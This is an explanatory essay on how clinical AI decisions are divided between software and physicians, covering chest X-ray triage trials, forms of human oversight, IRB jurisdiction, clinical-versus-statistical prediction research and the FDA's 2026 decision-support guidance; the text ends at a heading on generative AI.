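# Machine output and physician judgement in clinical AI: where the line lies and how institutional review boards can set it

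## Which decisions are at stake, and who divides them between machine and clinician

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in patient data, such as an image, a series of blood results or a doctor's notes, and produces a score, flag, finding, recommendation, draft or order. These are all called machine output. Hospitals use the software to sort patients, predict who will get worse, suggest treatment and, in a few services, settle cases that no clinician looks at. A hospital that adopts such software needs an allocation of decisions, a stated division of clinical decisions between the software and the clinicians.

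Suppose a 62-year-old lifelong smoker sees his family doctor about a cough and some weight loss, and the doctor orders a chest X-ray. Someone or something has to decide when a radiologist will read it, what it shows, what that means for this patient, whether he needs a CT scan (a more detailed X-ray study), how to treat him and what to tell him. Software could inform any of these six decisions, recommend an answer, or make the decision itself.

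| Decision | Software informs | Software recommends | Software takes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading order | Shows a score beside each waiting film | Marks one film as next to read | Moves the film up the list |
| Finding | Colours a suspect area on the image | Drafts "nodule, right upper lobe" for a radiologist to accept | Issues the report |
| Diagnosis | Gives a probability of cancer | Drafts "suspected lung cancer" | Records the diagnosis |
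| Further test | Displays the guideline on CT | Prepares a CT request for signature | Books the CT |
| Treatment | Lists options with survival figures | Ranks one option first | Places the order |
| What the patient is told | Gives the doctor a plain-language summary | Drafts the message | Sends the result to the patient |

Reading order looks like the easiest of these decisions to hand to a machine, since a clinician still reads every film. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested this on 93,326 X-rays from five National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. A program called qXR marked up all the films. On randomly chosen days it also sent an alert to the radiology worklist whenever it classed a film as abnormal, so that staff could report it immediately. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours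 to 34.1, but patients did not detectably get a CT scan or a diagnosis sooner. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without the alerts, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days against 46, a difference well within chance. The trial team suspects that the hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and bring the later tests forward.

Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, describe a public clinic in Singapore that gave its software a larger role. If the software classes a film as abnormal, a radiologist reports it the same day. If it classes the film as normal, the patient's own doctor can look at it and send the patient home, and the radiologist's report follows by the next day. The doctor can override either route. Whether the AI decides therefore depends on the task, because by default the software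 sets how soon the radiologist reports the film, but it only informs the doctor about the finding.

Tuberculosis screening is the clearest case of software deciding who gets a further test. The software scores each film, and anyone whose score is above a set threshold is sent for tuberculosis tests. The World Health Organization (WHO) accepts such programs in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. Its recommendation is conditional and based on low-certainty evidence, and WHO (2025) has kept it. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* gives the main drawback as the software's inability to detect other lung disease. A low score would therefore not help the smoker's doctor rule out a tumour.

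Whoever chooses that threshold decides in advance for every later patient. The Singapore team lowered theirs from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormal films. In local testing at the new setting, the software caught 93.2% of abnormal films, but nearly 9% of the films it classed as normal were abnormal. The lower threshold also reduced the number of films eligible for the quicker route. Over about ten weeks of 2025, the program classed 410 of 587 films as abnormal, leaving fewer than a third.

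A diagnosis can require more information than the image contains. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a normal X-ray in a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may still call for a CT. Software that reads only the image could be right about the finding, and the patient could still need the scan. Clinicians can also lose control of what patients are told, without anyone having planned it. Patients now open nearly half of radiology reports before the doctor who ordered the scan has seen them, according to *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). If software wrote the report, these patients would in effect get the news from software before a doctor could speak to them.

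### Advisory use, autonomous use and escalation

In advisory use, the software gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations, and the clinician decides each case. An older name for such software is clinical decision support (CDS). In autonomous use, the output takes effect without a clinician deciding that case. McNair and Price (2019), in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter for the US National Academy of Medicine, draw much the same line between assistance and automation. They also divide assistance into software that informs a clinician and software whose advice drives the care, with the clinician left to interpret that advice. The second kind is close to autonomous use, because a recommendation that nobody ever overrides works like a decision even if the product is labelled as advisory.

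Escalation means that the software, or a rule for its use, passes a case to a clinician. Most autonomous designs depend on it. Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?* describes the company's own product, ChestLink, which reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist only when it classifies the film as normal with very high confidence. The hospital's radiologist reports the rest.

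Under such a scheme, the number of films a hospital would hand over to software depends on how many the software doesn't escalate. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of a different product, which ran on live patient data with its output hidden from the treating staff. Over a year at five NHS hospital sites, the software classed 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal. Experts found 31 clinically significant misses, which the paper reports as 0.05% of all films. That figure makes the software look better than it should, because only the "normal" films would go without a radiologist, and 31 in 12,422 is about one in 400.

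### What "a human in the loop" can mean

Hospitals and vendors often respond to worries about clinical AI by promising a human in the loop. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls this idea "widely endorsed but poorly defined". It covers at least four arrangements, which protect patients to very different degrees.

A clinician may approve each case. This is in theory the strongest form of oversight, but also the slowest, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that it becomes rubber-stamping when case volume is high. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, blame time pressure, institutional constraints and automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output without enough checking. The clinician's incentives can also conflict. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, imagine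 a specialist who sees a harmless thyroid cyst where the software flags likely cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it requires a written justification and will harm the patient if the software is right. The Abulibdeh and Toro-Tobon papers are opinion pieces, and experiments are needed to measure how often clinicians approve wrong output.

Under a looser arrangement, such as ChestLink's, a clinician reviews only the cases that the software flags as uncertain. This protects patients from errors in those cases, but not from errors the software makes with high confidence.

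A clinician may instead audit a sample afterwards. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the films that software has reported as normal, because the usual checks for disagreement can't be done without a radiologist's report to compare against. An audit measures the error rate but does little for a patient whose film falls outside the sample. The sample also needs to be large. If one "normal" film in 400 hides a serious miss, a random audit of 400 films has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no misses.

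Finally, a human may have the power to restrict the tool or switch it off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a radiology example in which this power ranks above the others. A radiologist overrides one output, a governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses the term "human-in-command" for the person with ultimate authority over a system, including one that runs autonomously.

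The Singapore clinic does not fit neatly into any of the four. A radiologist there reads every film, but may read a "normal" one after the patient has gone home. Another doctor then checks the report and can call the patient back. A promise of human review therefore needs to specify when the review will happen as well as who will do it.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) goes further and argues that a person who is a required step in every decision is not, in that role, an overseer. It defines an overseer as someone who can step in from outside. This is partly a choice about how to use the word, but it explains how a hospital can literally keep a human in the loop and still have no working check. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary with a more practical test, which requires the reviewer to know the system, have time to assess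 its output, have the authority to challenge it and be able to intervene in practice. A radiologist with a full worklist may meet the other three conditions but lack the time.

### The bodies that draw the line

The device regulator acts first, deciding what a maker may sell and for what purpose. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though some decision support falls outside its device rules if, among other criteria, a clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Regulators and lawmakers set the boundary differently from place to place. ChestLink has European certification to report normal films on its own, while in the UK, Nash and colleagues explain, radiation rules require a human to sign every report. Some hospital managers see such rules as the main obstacle. Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing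 Radiologists With AI* reports that Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could already replace a great many radiologists if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist who, like Katz, has a stake in the answer, replied that AI-only reading would cause immediate harm and deaths.

Once a tool may be sold, the hospital AI committee, which approves and monitors AI tools in ordinary care, decides whether the hospital will use it and for which tasks. For example, a committee might buy software certified for autonomous reporting but permit only advisory use. AMIA describes the committee's work as a "governance loop" of deciding which tool goes where, who approves it, on what evidence and with what trade-offs.

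The treating clinician draws the line again with each patient by following the output, departing from it or asking a colleague. The system's design determines how much freedom the clinician has to do this. The Singapore doctors could override the default route in both directions. Where software reports a film on its own, a clinician can intervene only if the workflow lets them request a second reading.

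The fourth body is the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve most research on human participants in the United States. An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it, so it can settle which decisions the software may make within that study. Other countries have equivalent committees under other names. Britain has research ethics committees, and one in the east of England approved the trial of reading order. Canada has research ethics boards, and the Singapore group answers to a Domain Specific Review Board. The research ethics committee of a public hospital in São Paulo approved the study in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*.

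### Research, quality improvement and ordinary care

An IRB's authority depends on how regulations define research. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on human research, defines it as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. McNair and Price note that the rule binds federally funded studies and, in many instances, other studies at institutions that receive federal research money. The FDA has a separate definition for clinical investigations of products such as devices. The National Institutes of Health's guidance *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, whose title uses the US government's new term for AI, warns that the FDA's rules reach further because they make no exception for data stripped of names. A team that trains a disease-detecting program on old, anonymous patient data may therefore need IRB review.

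Three hospitals might run the smoker's X-ray through the same software for different purposes. The first uses it as its maker intended, which is ordinary care. The second uses it in a single clinic, measures how long reports take and adjusts the settings to improve its own service, which is quality improvement. In the third, investigators randomly assign days with or without the software to learn something that other hospitals can use, which is research. An IRB has authority only over the third, although the man's risk from a missed tumour could be the same in all three.

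The second hospital is hard to tell apart from the third, since quality improvement can also be systematic and staff often publish it. To count as research in the US, a project must be designed to produce knowledge that applies beyond the local service, and a plan to publish is not enough by itself.

Hospital AI mostly arrives by the first two routes, as purchased software or as quality improvement, which limits what an IRB can do about it. In the Singapore scheme, for example, the national regulator had licensed the software, and the clinic's parent group put it through local validation and an institutional review. The ethics-board approval that Kuang and colleagues report was for their study of the scheme, in which twenty doctors gave informed consent to be interviewed about using the tool. This was proper, because the interviews were research and the triage of patients' films was a service.

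This gap in IRB oversight can harm patients. Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* describes a widely used algorithm for finding patients with complex health needs, which underestimated the future needs of Black patients. The pathologist Brian Jackson notes in the article that the algorithm had no IRB oversight because hospitals had adopted it for case management. It is hard to know whether an IRB would have caught the bias, and Jackson doubts that IRB members always know the right questions to ask a software vendor.

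Even for research, US rules forbid an IRB to consider a study's downstream consequences, as Margaret Levi, a social scientist at Stanford, notes in the same article. An IRB can weigh the danger to patients in a trial of autonomous reporting, but not how the trial's success might later affect the training of radiologists. The bioethicist Phoebe Friesen and her colleagues have proposed that risk and uncertainty should trigger review, whether or not a project counts as research. That would require a change in the regulations, which IRBs cannot make.

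## Arguments about which decisions a clinician must keep

A committee with authority over a project still needs reasons to give one decision to software and keep another for a clinician. People who write about clinical AI mostly base their arguments on accuracy, patients' values, responsibility for the outcome, or the relationship between patient and clinician. These considerations can conflict, as when a program reads X-rays more accurately than a radiologist but the hospital wants the radiologist to sign the report and take responsibility for it.

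### Accuracy and the broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the accuracy argument its classic form in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared predictions that clinicians made by weighing facts about a person in their heads with predictions from a formula fixed in advance, which always gives the same answer for the same facts. In almost all of the roughly twenty studies that had tried both methods on the same people, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. Meehl also had to persuade his colleagues that the two methods were really in competition. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a later article on his work that shares the book's title, concludes that he succeeded.

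Clinicians still contributed useful observations, even when a formula was better at combining them. In one early comparison, a formula predicted how patients would fare after shock therapy much more accurately than a psychiatric staff meeting did. But the formula's inputs included the kind of vague impressions that psychiatrists routinely form about their patients.

Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas in health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they clearly outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of studies, while the experts clearly outperformed them in only 6% to 16%. Experience did not close the gap, and the experts did relatively worse when they had interview material. In many studies the two were about equally accurate,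 in which case the formula is preferable if it is cheaper and faster.

Statistical rules and clinicians seem more evenly matched in diagnosis. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, reviewed 31 studies that compared the two on the same patients. In 36 of 46 comparisons, rules and clinicians missed a similar share of diagnoses, though in nine of those the rule raised fewer false alarms. The rules missed more diagnoses in eight comparisons and fewer in two, and in those two they also raised more false alarms. Sanders and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect different thresholds for calling a patient ill.

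In one of their studies, of 8,138 emergency patients, clinicians judged 67% to be at low risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, and 3% of that group had one. The PERC rule, a checklist, put only 24% of patients in the low-risk group, and 1.3% of that group had a clot. If everyone outside the low-risk group had further tests, using the checklist instead of clinicians' judgement would catch about 17 more clots per 1,000 patients, but would also send about 410 more people without a clot for tests. The checklist is better only if missing one clot is worse than testing about 24 people unnecessarily.

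Of the 31 diagnostic studies, 27 had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. Researchers often applied a rule afterwards, when they may have known who had the disease, which probably made the rules look more accurate. But in 33 of the 46 comparisons, the clinicians had recorded their findings in a structured way, which may have improved their judgement. Neither review covers the software that now reads X-ray images directly. Meehl's finding is a good reason not to assume that the clinician is more accurate, but a hospital still has to compare the clinician with the software on the task it wants to hand over.

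Meehl himself described the best case for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction, because the broken leg is decisive and the formula doesn't account for it. In a hospital, software might flag a nodule on a smoker's X-ray, but the radiographer remembers that the patient still had a heart monitor sticker on his chest.

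The example is persuasive because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, so their wrong overrides outnumber their right ones.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) offers a modern way to look for broken legs, meaning relevant facts that a physician knows but an algorithm's data leave out. It groups patients whom the algorithm cannot distinguish using its data. If physicians' judgement still predicts how patients within a group will differ, the physicians must know such facts. Among 724 patients, adding the physicians' judgement cut the mean squared error, a measure of how far predictions fall from outcomes, from 0.1442 to 0.1362. A difference that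 small could easily be due to chance. The results also suggest that physicians might help with some groups of patients even if they add little on average, which would be a reason to ask for their judgement selectively.

A doctor can know the decisive fact and still decide badly by giving it the wrong weight. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) models doctors who have information that the algorithm lacks but process it incorrectly. In one scenario, even pooling the judgements of many doctors improves the results only a little.

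Part of a program's accuracy may also come from clinicians' judgement. For example, a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might use the fact that a doctor has already ordered blood cultures. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) compares the best possible prediction from a patient's other data with the best possible after adding traces of clinicians' assessments. A genuine improvement is not by itself evidence that the program could have spotted the problem before a clinician did. If a hospital let such a program act before anyone had assessed the patient, the program would lose some of the information that made it accurate.

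### Values

Suppose the smoker turns out to have advanced lung cancer. One treatment may give him a few more months, but with more pain and more days in hospital. With another, he would be comfortable but die sooner. The right choice depends on what he wants from the time he has left, so even a perfect forecast of both outcomes would not settle it.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) draw on the physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that a clinician must work out what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They accept that software can help list the available treatments, but argue that deciding what should be done takes the practical wisdom to fit the evidence to one person's values and circumstances. Where a tool has proved more accurate than clinicians, they think clinicians have a duty to consult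 it, but not to defer to it.

Values also affect decisions that look factual. Whoever sets a threshold has to judge whether one missed clot is worse than 24 unnecessary work-ups. The Singapore clinic made a similar judgement when it lowered its threshold. Individual patients and their doctors don't choose these thresholds, so leaving treatment decisions to clinicians isn't enough to protect patients' values. The hospital also has to decide who sets the thresholds and whose priorities they should reflect.

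A defender of the machine can reply that clinicians often get patients' values wrong. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites research in which doctors believed that 71% of breast cancer patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, when the figure among patients was 7%. This seriously weakens the claim that clinicians should have the last word because they understand what patients want. But it gives little support for leaving the decision to software, because software that learns from past treatment decisions would learn from choices those same doctors had shaped. The patient has the best claim to decide, and the clinician can ask what the patient wants.

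Some patients can't say what treatment they want. Rid and Wendler (2014) proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use the choices of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would choose. If it were more accurate than relatives are, replacing their judgement with its estimate would at least be worth considering, since a wrong guess could mean treatment that the patient would have refused. But some people want their family to decide for them even if the family might guess wrong, and using the predictor instead would not respect that wish.

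The values argument also allows software to act once the patient has chosen a goal. For example, a patient with diabetes agrees on a target glucose range with a clinician, and an automated insulin pump then adjusts the doses.

### Responsibility

Suppose that software missed a tumour on the smoker's film and reported the film as normal, and no radiologist read it. The family doctor relied on the report, the hospital followed the maker's instructions, and the engineers could not have foreseen how their program would handle this film. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, hold that medical AI has no moral status, so the duties stay with people, but they acknowledge that it is unclear who is responsible for an accident. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The makers and users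 of a machine that learns can't fully predict what it will do, and it seems unfair to blame them for something they could neither foresee nor control.

Hospitals already spread responsibility across teams, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that opaque programs create a new gap in responsibility. Each member of a team can explain their own part and colleagues can question it, whereas nobody can reconstruct how an opaque program reached its output. The difference is real but smaller than they suggest. For image-reading tools, their own minimum is that clinicians know how well the tool performed in validation, how it tends to fail, and what kinds of patients supplied its training data. Clinicians rely on many blood tests on much the same basis, without following the chemistry.

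The usual remedy is meaningful human control, a phrase from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting or not acting. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their responsibility for it. That person could be a designer or a hospital manager who never sees the patient.

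Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that the treating clinician should keep control. In their view, the clinician must understand the output's limits and be free to set it aside and to choose which of the hospital's tools to use, and patients must know that AI is involved. They also oppose workflows that make it easier to accept an output than to reject it, such as a screen that moves on when the clinician accepts but requires a written reason when the clinician disagrees.

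The objection to requiring written reasons for overrides fits poorly with the accuracy evidence. The requirement helps if clinicians override too often, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded, because it discourages overrides, but it makes things worse if they mostly accept wrong output. Which problem is more common probably differs from tool to tool, and a hospital can find out by recording both acceptances and overrides and checking later which were right.

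Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that putting a human nominally in charge of an automated system can do harm. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over the system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. A radiologist who has to sign machine-drafted reports with only seconds for each would be in a similar position.

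Human sign-off therefore doesn't close the responsibility gap by itself, because whoever takes the blame also needs control over the decision. A hospital could give its clinicians the time, information and authority to decide each case, or it could let the software act and share liability with the software's maker. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would reject the second option, but the responsibility gap alone doesn't rule it out.

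*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, an essay on the website of Becker's Hospital Review, holds that competence does not replace accountability. A medical student with perfect exam scores still may not practise alone. A patient harmed by a physician can sue or complain to a licensing board, and in extreme cases the physician can face criminal charges. The essay argues that trust in medicine requires identifiable people who can be held accountable in these ways. Patients can also identify and sue hospitals and manufacturers, but these organisations are less able to offer one person who knows the case and can explain what happened.

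### Someone who can answer the patient

The same essay argues that the relationship with a clinician is sometimes part of the treatment. When a patient describes past trauma, what they say and how useful it is depend on whether they trust the listener and think the listener has a stake in what happens next. According to the essay, this is likely to matter most in mental health, palliative care, chronic disease and decisions about surgery. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how well treatment works, so trials could test it.

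Omeljančiuk and colleagues draw on Pellegrino for an argument that doesn't depend on such results. Pellegrino held that medicine has an internal morality, meaning duties that follow from its purpose, the good of a sick and dependent person who has asked for help. Clinicians take on these duties through an "act of profession", a public commitment to use their skill for the patient. Software can't make such a commitment or be moved by someone's suffering. On this view, even if the software gives good advice, a hospital that hands the encounter to it leaves the patient with nobody to trust.

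Robert Veatch, an American bioethicist, disputed the basis of this view in *The Impossibility of a Morality Internal to Medicine* (2001). He argued that medicine's purposes have to come from moral, religious and philosophical beliefs outside it. If he is right, doctors have no special authority to say what patients should get from medicine. One patient might want a long talk with a doctor, while another might want a fast and accurate answer, whether from a person or a machine.

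Omeljančiuk and colleagues are especially open to this criticism when they discuss consent. They say that a patient's right to give or refuse consent should not extend to limiting the clinician's choice of tools, including AI. Their framework is meant to protect patients' dignity, but under it a patient who wants no AI in their care would have to accept a clinician's decision to use it.

Gordon and Gunkel deny that a lack of inner properties such as free will excludes machines from moral agency, and they look to relationships instead. Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that the relationship that counts in medicine is the face-to-face encounter, which AI cannot enter. This reply comes close to assuming its conclusion. It also fits some parts of medicine badly, since many patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan.

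Someone who fully accepts Pellegrino's view still has little reason to keep every decision with a clinician. The smoker would lose a conversation with a clinician if software sent him the diagnosis, but not if it sorted the radiologist's worklist. Omeljančiuk and colleagues acknowledge that AI can free up clinicians' time for patients, so handing over some routine work might even strengthen the clinician-patient relationship they want to protect.

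### When a human check is worth its cost

For routine decisions, a hospital can start with a simple calculation. Let *m* be the machine's error rate when it acts alone and *h* the error rate after a human has reviewed its output. Let *H* be the harm that one error does and *r* the cost of one review, both in the same unit. Without review, the expected cost per case is *m* × *H*. With review, it is *h* × *H* + *r*. The machine should act alone when the first sum is smaller, which simplifies to:

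(*m* − *h*) × *H* < *r*

Review is not worth doing when the harm it prevents is smaller than the burden of doing it. If the machine errs in 2% of cases, review lowers that to 1%, and each review carries a burden of 0.5 units, then review fails this test when an error causes less than 50 units of harm on average.

| Harm of one error | Expected cost, machine alone | Expected cost, with review | Cheaper choice |
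|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.5 | Review |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Machine alone |

The two options are equally good when an error does 50 units of harm. A hospital might therefore sensibly let a program sort a worklist but not choose a cancer treatment, even if its error rate is the same for both tasks.

In the silent trial by Storey and colleagues, about one in 400 "normal" films contained a serious miss. If radiologists would have caught all of these misses, reviewing the "normal" films is worthwhile when the harm from a serious miss is more than about 400 times the cost of a reading. If they would have caught half, the threshold is about 800 times. At a hypothetical £5 a reading, the break-even harm would be £2,000 or £4,000, and a missed lung tumour is surely worse than that. But where radiologists are scarce, reviewing these films also harms other patients by delaying the reading of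 theirs, which could mean that review is not worthwhile.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Missed clots and unnecessary scans need separate error rates and separate values for harm, and the harm differs between patients. Someone who would refuse cancer treatment anyway loses less from a missed tumour than someone who would want every available treatment. A hospital that enters one average value for *H* is making a value judgement for all its patients.

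Adding up cases one at a time can also understate the danger of a fault that recurs across cases. Zhang and Zhang warn that a flaw in an automated system may endanger more patients than one doctor's misdiagnosis, because the system repeats the error. The formula also leaves out accountability, so it could favour letting the machine act alone in a hospital where nobody has agreed to answer for its mistakes, or where patients have no one to ask about them.

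The most practical difficulty is that hospitals seldom know *h*. They can't assume reviewers will catch errors at the same rate as when working alone, because seeing the output may change the reviewers' judgement. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians uncritically accept a machine's false confirmation of their own view in 5% to 30% of decisions. If reviewers overturn more correct outputs than wrong ones, *h* is higher than *m*, and review does harm even when it is free.

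Measuring the difference takes many cases. In the example with a harm of 100, review is worthwhile only if it cuts the error rate by more than half a percentage point. A trial with separate groups would need roughly 11,000 cases in each to reliably distinguish a 2% error rate from a 1.5% one.

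## Where laws and professional rules place the line

Few laws list the medical decisions a clinician must make, and most set the line indirectly. American device law, for instance, exempts some software from regulation if a clinician can check the basis for its advice, and European law will make hospitals appoint people to oversee high-risk systems. The rules also differ in force. Hospitals and software makers must obey statutes, whereas FDA guidance only describes how the agency interprets the law, and medical associations use their policies to advise doctors and press legislators.

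### The four criteria in US device law

Software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device in the United States, so the FDA regulates it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support out of that category. The exemption appears in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, on the federal government's publishing site. Software has to meet four criteria, all of which concern its intended purpose:

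1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
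4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding about a patient.

The ban on analysing images excludes every X-ray program discussed so far from the exemption. Software that reads the smoker's film is a device even if a radiologist also reads the film and makes every decision. But software that took the radiologist's written finding of a nodule and listed the follow-up scans in a guideline could be exempt. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, gives the similar example of a program that uses a radiologist's report of low bone density to list follow-up options. The guidance also treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern, which makes software that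 analyses the stream a device. This part of the law therefore depends on the kind of data and is little help in determining who decides.

The FDA recommends that software makers meet the requirement for independent review by stating who should use the software and for which patients, identifying the data it needs, and explaining in plain language how they developed and tested it. The output should also show the clinician what is known and unknown about the patient. A maker can take another approach if the clinician can still review the basis for the advice, and may need to test this with users.

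Two of the FDA's examples show how the requirement works. Both are programs that produce lists for a clinician without analysing an image. One lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. The other lists options for following up a mammogram, using the written report and other information in the patient's record.

| What the clinician gets | Kidney disease program | Mammogram program |
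|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Clearly stated | Clearly stated |
| Time to review the advice | Enough | Enough |
| Data the program uses | Clearly identified | Not adequately disclosed |
| Evidence behind the program | Named guidelines, with information on the studies behind them | 100,000 cases from ten sites, with too little detail on the patients or on whether the test data were independent |
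| Reasons in this patient's case | How the record matches the guideline, and which data are missing | Nothing on the variables that mattered most |
| Result | Exempt | Device |

The mammogram program might well be the more accurate of the two, but accuracy would not help it qualify, because the exemption is for software whose advice a clinician can check. A company can still legally sell software that does not qualify, but it has to satisfy the device rules. This arrangement is reasonable in principle, because either the clinician can judge the advice or a regulator can demand evidence about the product.

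The criterion is weak because it concerns only what the software is meant to make possible. If doctors accepted every suggestion from the kidney program without opening the guideline, the program would still be exempt. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring exempt software back under the device rules after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. In making that finding, the Secretary must consider whether clinicians have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for the advice. But the Secretary must also publish the evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment, so this power is better suited to dealing with a dangerous product than with a hospital whose reviewers are careless.

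### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its new guidance, replacing a 2022 version, on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, presented the guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI, although the text mentions AI only in passing. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency did not seek public comment first, which is unusual for a change of this size.

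The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific answer instead of a list of options. When good practice allowed only one answer, a maker might have to add poor options to make a list. Under the new policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

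Lawyers disagree about whether software that gives a single recommendation can now fall outside the definition of a device under this policy. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a law firm's client note, concludes that it can. Gonzalez and Newberger conclude that such software still fails the third criterion and that the FDA has merely chosen not to act. The guidance supports their reading, because it keeps the rule that a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" fails and describes the new policy as enforcement discretion. A hospital that buys such a product may therefore be using an unreviewed device, and the FDA could reverse its policy without any change in the law.

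The policy also leaves open who decides that only one option is appropriate. The law firm Covington notes that the guidance gives developers no method for determining when this is the case. The antibiotic example makes the problem worse, since doctors can often reasonably choose between several drugs. If the smoker had advanced cancer, part of his choice would already be made if a program showed him and his doctor only one treatment.

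Still, the old rule requiring more than one option on the screen probably protected patients less than it appeared to. The FDA already accepted a list of treatments in order of priority, and a hurried doctor can take the first one without considering the others.

The agency also relaxed its position on risk scores. The 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a patient's risk of a specific disease. The FDA has removed that statement and now says it will tolerate a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will not tolerate the program if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance, or if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger accept that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but worry that risk scores without proper validation could harm patients.

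### What it kept

The FDA still holds the concern behind the 24-hour example. It does not think software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the requirement for independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for that review. In 2022 the agency tied this concern mainly to the third criterion, which covers recommendations. It now discusses the concern mostly under the fourth, which covers independent review. This fits the statute better, though some examples of urgent software still fail both criteria.

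A sepsis alarm uses information in the patient's record to detect a life-threatening condition and alert a clinician. It is a device, even if it analyses no images or signals, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision. By the same reasoning, the FDA would tolerate a program that recommends either conservative care or a surgical referral for chronic back pain, but would regulate one that did so for back pain after an accident, when the patient might need immediate treatment.

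Automation bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice from software, or to fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA holds that this bias increases when people have to act quickly, since they have less time to consider other information.

Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA's only citation for automation bias is a 2004 paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. One old aviation paper is thin support for a rule about medicine, but a simpler justification is that even an unbiased clinician needs time to check the basis for a recommendation. A better criticism is that the FDA, as Covington notes, still hasn't said when a decision becomes time-critical. A maker can infer from the examples that 24 hours is too short and a year is long enough, but the guidance gives no rule for a prediction about next week.

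### Generative AI and degrees of autonomy

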